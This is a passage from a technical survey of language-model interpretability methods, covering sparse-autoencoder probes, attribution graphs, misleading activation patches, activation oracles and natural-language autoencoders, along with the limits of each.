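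The standard approach is a supervised probe, which learns from labelled examples to separate the yes cases from the no cases. Kantamneni and colleagues built the SAE version by picking the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two groups and fitting a probe to those alone. If SAE features correspond to concepts, this should help when there are few examples or some of the labels are wrong, because the probe has fewer irrelevant patterns to fit.

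To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and applies it to new texts. They compared the results with and without SAE probes as an option. With plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and having the option made the results slightly worse on average. SAE probes gave no average benefit with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. On eight questions where the new texts differed from the training texts, such as being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes. One of the features chosen to detect mentions of a living room was actually about equipment for scientific experiments.

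Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results and add similar ones. In a study with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using the SAE, and so did an ordinary probe. Prompting and fine-tuning were also both better than the SAE at making a model talk about a chosen concept. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Part of the explanation is that the SAE discards some of the information in the original activation, so a probe on the SAE's features has access to less information than a probe on the activation itself.

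But in all these tests, the researcher names the concept first. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody can name it beforehand. To build a probe for "mentions a protest", someone has to think of protests. An SAE trained on news headlines instead produces a list of candidate concepts, and researchers can then check which of them predict how many people click. Similarly, in the line-break study, which looked inside a model, researchers made more progress with a large dictionary than with probes.

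This distinction explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in their datasets, which are discoveries in Peng and colleagues' sense. The SAEs found some, but simpler methods then found much the same things. However, those searches started from a labelled dataset with a known question, which narrows what there is to find. It is harder to test whether simpler methods can also match SAEs in an open-ended search, because no one has a complete list of a model's concepts to score the results against.

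An incomplete dictionary can still be useful for discovery. One with features for only 60% of London's boroughs can reveal that a model is representing Hackney when nobody expected it to. But it can't rule out that the model is representing Camden, because Camden may be one of the boroughs without a feature. A second dictionary might not settle the matter either. Delisle and Tan cite an experiment on Llama 3 8B in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers retrained the SAE on the same data. If someone already suspects Camden, a probe trained on examples of it would probably detect it better.

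## Attribution graphs: how much of one answer can be traced

A sparse autoencoder can show that a feature for Texas is active, but not what activated it or how it affected the answer. An attribution graph adds those connections for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges represent the effect of one node on another. The best-known version comes from two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

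### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs are the main obstacle to drawing such a graph. Their neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs, and most neurons respond to many unrelated things. Even if we know the features before and after an MLP, we can't easily tell which earlier features produced which later ones.

A transcoder learns to do the MLP's job with parts that are easier to interpret. It reads the MLP's input, computes a few active features from it, and uses them to predict the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

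a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,ℓ′→ℓ a_ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activities, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared prediction error across all layers, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the graph, because models often amplify the same information several times in a row. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer graph hides this if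 the model itself works that way.

A low prediction error doesn't guarantee that a transcoder has found the model's real parts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a small model designed so that only eight MLP neurons per layer are active at a time, which let them compare learned features with the neurons that produce the output. An ordinary transcoder for one layer had an error of 1%, but the average cosine similarity between the direction each neuron writes and the closest feature's direction was 0.71. A sparse autoencoder did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a cosine similarity of 0.47.

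### Correcting the copy with error nodes

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often this model and the original had the same most likely next token. For an 18-layer research model, the two agreed 50% of the time with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so 50% isn't the rate for ordinary text. The figure also applies only to the research model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder had a higher reconstruction error (21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model).

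Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, so they can build up. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy by adding back, at each layer and token position, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. Each difference becomes an error node in the graph. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values from the original run.

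The corrected copy, or local replacement model, reproduces the original model's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to that input. The exact match does not measure coverage, since it would still be perfect if the transcoder had no features and the error nodes supplied the whole MLP output.

What the correction and freezing do provide is a simple rule for the edges. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target t is

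A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the source's activity and w_s→t is the total weight of the fixed paths between them. If a feature for Texas has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2. All the incoming contributions add up to the target's score before the threshold. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so it's a dead end for anyone tracing the answer backwards.

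### Completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the answer. Replacement is the share of influence that runs from prompt tokens to the answer through features alone.

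To compute them, we take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 100%. Here is a small invented graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas:

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| The answer "Austin" | 80% "say Austin" feature, 20% error |
| "Say Austin" feature | 50% "Texas" feature, 30% the word "capital", 20% error |
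| "Texas" feature | 60% the word "Dallas", 40% error |

Two paths lead from the prompt to the answer. The path from "capital" carries 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the influence, and the path from "Dallas" carries 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The replacement score is therefore 0.48, and the remaining 0.52 of the influence starts at error nodes.

For completeness, the answer has a weight of 1, "say Austin" has 0.8, and "Texas" has 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The shares of their input that don't come from errors are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so completeness is

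(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.76

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for each step, whereas an error anywhere along a path reduces the replacement score.

The same gap appears in one of the published graphs, for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Most of the difference in replacement probably comes from the number of steps at which influence can be lost. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If every step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep about 60%. If every step keeps 78%, 3.7 steps keep about 40%. However, the cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths may not match the paths in the model itself.

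Because both scores use absolute values, they also don't measure net effects. Suppose a feature adds 6 to the score of "Austin" and an error node subtracts 4. The feature accounts for 60% of the total absolute effect, although the score of "Austin" would be three times as high without the error node. A graph could have a high completeness score and still omit what made the model choose one answer over another.

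### From the full graph to a readable one

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer and remove the rest. Their default settings reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while completeness typically falls by 20%. When they score a pruned graph, everything they removed counts as error. For a prompt that ends in an invented acronym, stricter pruning had these effects:

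| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the papers are simpler still, because the researchers group related features by hand and leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. They intentionally don't score these diagrams, so the version most readers see has no coverage figure.

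Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure gives "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they add that this is hard to quantify precisely. The figure is a kind of task coverage, but the team chose the prompts and judged for itself which results were satisfying. The published cases all come from the successful quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even in those they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

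Some of the failures come from error nodes. In one example, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling, and Claude refuses. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what activated the refusal features. Other failures come from inactive features. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. If Claude makes up an answer, the explanation may be that these features are inactive, but the graph normally omits inactive features.

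### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In one successful case, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when it has to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

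Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

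This is good evidence that the model identifies the state and uses it to choose the capital. But the graph leaves parts of the computation unexplained. It shows what information about Dallas and "capital" attention moves to the end of the sentence, without explaining why the heads move it. It also doesn't show how the model's neurons store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, because the transcoder has replaced those neurons. Some of the influence also starts at error nodes.

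The tests are also only partly independent of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, an experiment is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because it sends the same vector along the same fixed paths they used to calculate the edge. The informative results are the effects further downstream. They also often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity, because setting them to zero changes the answer too little. They suspect this happens because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

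Addition shows how precise the predictions are. For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

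In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine of about 0.8), but they diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects a few layers away than for long chains.

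### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs include the information that attention heads copy from earlier positions, but they treat each head's choice of positions as fixed.

Attribution graphs don't show why attention heads attend to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the most interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues use the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally", which is correct but unhelpful. Researchers had already found heads in much smaller models that attend to the word that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Here, such heads attend to "Sally" because it comes after the earlier "Aunt", but the graph omits that reason.

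The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because of information at option B, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers investigated further and found three features that are active on correct options and play a crucial role, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

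To explain the choice, we need to look at the dot product that a head uses to score an earlier position. If the activations at both positions are sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ (W_Q f_i) · (W_K g_j), summed over all pairs i, j

Here f_i are the feature vectors at the current position, g_j are those at the earlier one, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices the head uses to transform them. In the example about Aunt Sally, a large contribution might come from "the current word is Aunt" paired with "the previous word was Aunt". The number of pairs makes this difficult. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, and several heads may contribute to the same effect.

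Researchers now have ways to investigate why an attention head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) finds small, interpretable subspaces in which a head's queries and keys match. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) builds a single graph that also scores how strongly one component affects where another attends.

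A full explanation of why a head attends to one position also has to cover the positions that got less attention, because the softmax turns the head's scores into shares of a fixed total. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 3 and the only other candidate a score of 1. "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the other score rises to 3, "Sally" gets 50%, although its own score hasn't changed.

We can also make attention simpler by changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* trains GPT-2 further so that its attention becomes sparse.

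In one example from this 2025 paper, five heads in the retrained model accounted for 80% of the attention-based connections between features, compared with more than forty in the original model. This simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, though, and the original may still use that many heads for the same computation.

### Tracing the model's own neurons

Error nodes exist because a transcoder only approximates the MLPs. Arora and colleagues avoid them by building circuits from the model's own neurons, without having to train a transcoder. They still freeze attention and treat the nonlinear steps as linear when they calculate which neurons matter, but they run the final tests on the original model.

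Their coverage figures come from ablation, so these aren't comparable with the two graph scores. Besides faithfulness, they report a different measure that they also call completeness, which is the share of the behaviour that remains when the circuit's own neurons are set to their average values. The ideal score is 0. Their circuit of about 200 neurons for verb agreement came close to perfect on both measures. Its near-zero completeness score makes a backup circuit among the remaining neurons unlikely.

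These figures are much better than those for attribution graphs, but they cover only one grammatical choice in sentences built from four templates, with the attention heads still working throughout. They also show only that the 200 neurons are enough, which doesn't mean anyone understands what each one does. Arora and colleagues went further with the capitals task from Lindsey and colleagues. They found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them.

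### Models trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train a model whose parts are easier to interpret from the start. In a weight-sparse model, training forces nearly all the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) measures what share of the nonzero MLP weights have a short explanation.

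They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a collection of texts the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units, restoring it where the rule applies recovers 8 units (80%), and restoring it everywhere else recovers 1 (10%). The rule's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it scores 80%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text.

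| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary small model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The last column is the safest to use because it excludes rules that passed by luck on one piece of text.

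All these percentages count only nonzero weights. About 99% of the weights in the Python model are zero and need no explanation. If we counted them as explained, coverage would be 99% plus 15% of the remaining 1%, or 99.15%, but that figure would mostly measure how sparse the model is. Even the 15% are explained only in a limited sense, because a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

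Sparsity also limits how well a model of a given size predicts text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say only that weight-sparse models keep "some language modeling capability", and that the model trained on stories has a dense output stage to recover some of the lost performance. Korznikov and colleagues give numbers for a different kind of sparsity, in which most neurons are inactive at any moment but the weights needn't be zero. Their main model has 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, with eight active at a time. An ordinary model reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse one needed eight times the width. But the sparse model's neurons were much easier to describe. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether the neuron would be active on a text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary model. On 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit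 of at most 50 neurons gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models and found that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires making the model only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. They take this as a sign that large sparse models might not have to perform worse. But all 35 models have five layers and were trained on short children's stories, so applying the formula to a frontier model is a very long extrapolation.

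Applying the coverage figures to dense frontier models would be even less justified. In the weight test, the dense models scored 1.5% or less even though they were tiny. Hardly any single weight in them had a large effect, so individual weights are probably the wrong unit for dense models, and the low scores don't mean that 98% of a dense model is inexplicable. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller dense MLP to imitate their sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. Someone who understood every neuron in the sparse version still couldn't read the dense one neuron by neuron.

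Researchers could do the reverse and train a sparse model to imitate a dense frontier model. The sparse model would then be another replacement model, so they would have to check whether it reaches its answers in the same way as the original.

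## Readings that look right but do not show what the model uses

A sparse copy of a model could reach the same answers as the original through a different computation. Interventions on the original model can also mislead, because an intervention may change the answer exactly as predicted but act through a part of the network that does nothing in ordinary use. The readout then wrongly appears to show what the model relies on.

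The lens showed "Spanish", but a failed swap revealed that the model's continuation didn't depend on it. A misleading reading like this is harder to notice when the intervention succeeds.

### A patch that works through an unused coordinate

In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input, store an activation, and insert it during a run on another input. If a sentence about the Colosseum then ends in "Paris" instead of "Rome", the inserted activation seems to carry the location. Subspace patching is more selective. It replaces only the amount of the activation along one direction v of length 1:

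h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network turns a number x into three coordinates, (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first coordinate carries x, but the output does not depend on it. The second would affect the output strongly, but it is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

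Suppose the base input is −1, so the activation is (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1. The source input is 1, with activation (1, 0, 1) and output 1. We patch along the sum of the first two coordinates, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source measures 1/√2 along v and the base −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1, 0):

| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
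| Second coordinate | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Sum of the first two | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the sum flips the answer completely, although the third coordinate is still −1. Neither of the first two coordinates can do this alone. The first differs between the two inputs but does not affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second, which they call dormant, can affect the output but has the same value for both inputs.

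Ablation wouldn't expose the problem either. Removing the same direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (½, −½, 1), and the output falls to 0, as if we had erased the concept.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in the Mary-and-John task. To choose the right name, GPT-2 small uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this information. The method uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best produces the intended change in output. They ran the search at layer 8, once in the residual stream and once in the MLP's neurons, which earlier work had found to contribute little.

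The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers into the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space are disconnected, meaning that changes along them have no effect on anything later. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
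|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Patching all the neurons at once even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch there is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

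In the residual stream, the patch worked about equally well in all three versions. (Every direction there connects to something later, so the part removed was the one that the name-mover heads don't read.) The residual stream is less prone to the problem because every update at a token position passes through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP through the connection beside it.

The pattern also appeared in the larger GPT-2 XL, where patches in MLP layers changed the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome. The pattern may explain why a method for editing facts in a model's weights also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

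### The reply, and what the exchange settled

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them helped to develop. They agree that the pattern will be common in MLPs but reject the word "illusion", because a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. Inputs can make activations vary in directions that later layers don't use.

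To show this, they apply the test to the toy network's third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the real pathway. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part keeps 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the real pathway.

The 20% depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patched activation is (−1, 0.8, −0.6) and the output is 1, so the full effect returns. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, which seems to be a mistake. But their general point still holds, because the misleading direction gives the same result after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the real pathway does, so the test can't distinguish the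 two in this network.

Makelov and colleagues concede something similar in a footnote. Rotating the toy network's coordinates can make the misleading direction take the role of the third coordinate, so calling one of them "real" is a choice made for exposition. But in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them, which are separate parts of the network.

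Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. A fall in the model's confidence from 50.5% to 50.25% would roughly halve the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three with an effect this large would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the factual examples was fitted to a single pair of facts and probably wouldn't work for others.

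The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 keeps the information. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream changed the answer as intended 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the MLP. They still dispute how to describe the MLP direction. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the answer. To claim that the model normally uses that direction, we also need to know what writes to it and what reads from it. Makelov and colleagues provide this evidence for their residual-stream direction. The heads known to supply the position information write to it, and it has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

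### Could lens swaps have the same problem?

Swaps with the Jacobian lens act on the residual stream, so they avoid the bypass around an MLP. Lens vectors are also average gradients, which give no weight to a direction that never affects the output. In the toy network, the lens vector would equal the output weights, (0, 2, 1), with a zero for the disconnected first coordinate.

However, it gives the most weight to the dormant second coordinate. Patching along this vector produces the activation (−1, 0.8, −0.6) from above. The output rises by 2, of which 1.6 comes from the dormant coordinate and 0.4 from the third. A gradient measures how the output would change if a coordinate changed, whether or not it ever does. Averaging over 1,000 prompts doesn't remove this problem.

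The toy network also shows a weakness in splitting a concept vector into a lens component and a remainder. The natural difference between inputs points along (1, 0, 1). Its component along the lens vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which leaves a remainder of (1, −0.4, 0.8). The remainder contains most of the real pathway's coordinate, yet its effect on the output is 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. In a linear network, the lens component accounts for the entire effect on the output by construction.

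This concern applies most to tasks where the model names the concept, and less to two-hop questions, where the answer is a different word. The clamp controls also showed that the model's own layers write to the lens coordinates, so dormant directions are unlikely to explain the two-hop results entirely, though they could still inflate the success rates.

A more direct control would use pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as spiders and ants. Researchers could find the directions along which the activations differ and restrict the swap to those. In the toy network, this means patching along (1, 0, 1), which changes the answer through the third coordinate alone. If restricted swaps worked as well as ordinary ones, dormant directions could not explain the effect. Researchers could also replace the whole activation. If that has no effect but patching a single direction has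 a strong one, the single-direction result is suspicious.

### Finding a feature and finding a lever

Researchers usually choose features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether intervening on those features also affects the behaviour. They used eleven tasks and four model-SAE pairs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

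They prove that observation alone can't answer this in general. The toy network shows why. Its activations always have the form (x, 0, x), so output weights of (0, 2, 1), (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1) would all produce the same outputs. No amount of ordinary data could tell us which coordinate matters. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of an intervention from the model's gradient:

predicted effect = E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)]

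Here Δ(h) is the change the intervention makes to the activation, and ∇F(h) measures how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the activation. They compared these predictions with those of linear probes, which estimate from ordinary runs how the output varies with a feature's activity. When removing a single feature had a nonzero effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, and the probes did so in 17–35%. The probes may do worse than chance partly because they use only the final token position, so they predict no change for a feature that is active only at earlier positions.

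In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by an observational score barely changed that probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, so their results across tasks are better evidence. In those results, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probe.

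A large predicted effect still doesn't show that the model relies on a feature, because the prediction depends on the intervention. In the toy network, pushing the dormant coordinate upwards has the largest predicted effect of the three, but removing it has a predicted effect of zero. The coordinate would work very well for controlling the output, even though the network never uses it.

The link between a feature's activity and its effect can also weaken on new text. In Munigety's study of GPT-2, some features kept their firing patterns when the prompts changed, but their causal effects fell substantially. A monitor based on such a feature could keep detecting a concept after the feature no longer had much effect on the answer.

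### Asking questions of an activation

Researchers can also read an activation by training a language model to describe it in sentences. Such models, called activation oracles, answer questions such as "What language is this text in?" *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that oracles trained on a varied set of tasks matched or exceeded the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

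Researchers train an oracle on activations for which they already know some of the answers. In one dataset, an initial instruction determines a property of a conversation, for instance that the assistant will talk about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation and a question about that property, and learns to give the known answer. Many oracles are first trained to reproduce the words just before the point where researchers took the activation. An oracle can express relationships that a word list can't, such as who did what to whom, but it has learned only from cases where someone could work out the answer from the text.

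The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, when asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, made up an explanation about a memorable brand name. They used only one narrow question dataset, so better training might reduce such errors.

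### Rebuilding an activation from a description

The main subject of that paper is the natural-language autoencoder, which needs no questions. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, in under 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes both better at reducing

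‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression and the verbaliser with reinforcement learning. In the open-model versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to the best reconstructions.

This goal does not require readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage, and trained both models on its summaries before the main training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a penalty later keeps the verbaliser close to this writing style. The descriptions thus sound like insights into a model's thoughts from the start, whether or not they are accurate.

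Written descriptions of a model's internals can be useful even when they do not show what the model uses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker writing in a second language, whereas a word list might have shown only "Russian". This led Anthropic to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

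Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. When Opus 4.6 had to rhyme with "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the steering worked only about half the time. Because the edited description contains "mouse", the added vector might just have made that word more likely.

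A second test avoids this objection. The model had to give an odd number while its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't specify which number to choose. But the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Like any successful patch, both tests show that a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally uses it.

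### What the reconstruction score measures

Natural-language autoencoders have an obvious coverage score, the variance explained by the rebuilt activation. It rises from about 0.3–0.4 after the summary stage to 0.6–0.8 at the end of training. This isn't comparable with the Jacobian lens's figure of one tenth, which measures the excess over random directions. The score also depends on the reconstructor's knowledge as well as the description. The reconstructor is a large language model, so given "a passage about Korean royal history", it can fill in much of what such activations usually contain.

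A description can also identify an activation without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method. His descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the useful information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. Removing contradictory claims reduced it much more. Inconsistent guesses apparently help the reconstructor, even though they make the description worse for a human reader.

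A correct statement may still reveal little about the model's computation. The verbaliser isn't given the prompt, but the activation carries a lot of information about it, and descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the prompt word for word. These quotes show what the activation contains, which may not be what the model uses. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a harder test, in which the description of an English essay should reveal the writer's native language. A verbaliser can't pass this test just by quoting the essay, unless the essay names the language.

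The verbaliser could still pass by adding its own inferences. Suppose an activation contains "Dallas", but the model hasn't yet computed the state. The verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so it has learned that Dallas is in Texas and might write "Texas". The description would then report a step that hasn't happened, much as the tuned lens can show an answer too early. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could do this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Li and colleagues indicating that descriptions can reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge. Researchers could check for this by removing the Texas direction from the activation. If the description still mentioned Texas, the verbaliser would probably be inferring it.

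### Right themes, invented details

Some statements in the descriptions are false, and researchers call these confabulations. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that didn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were right more often than specific details, and that even false statements usually had some connection to the text.

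Lek and colleagues measured how common such readings are in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model was given only the description and had to answer questions about the original text or pick its true continuation from ten candidates. A second judge model compared each claim in the description with the text.

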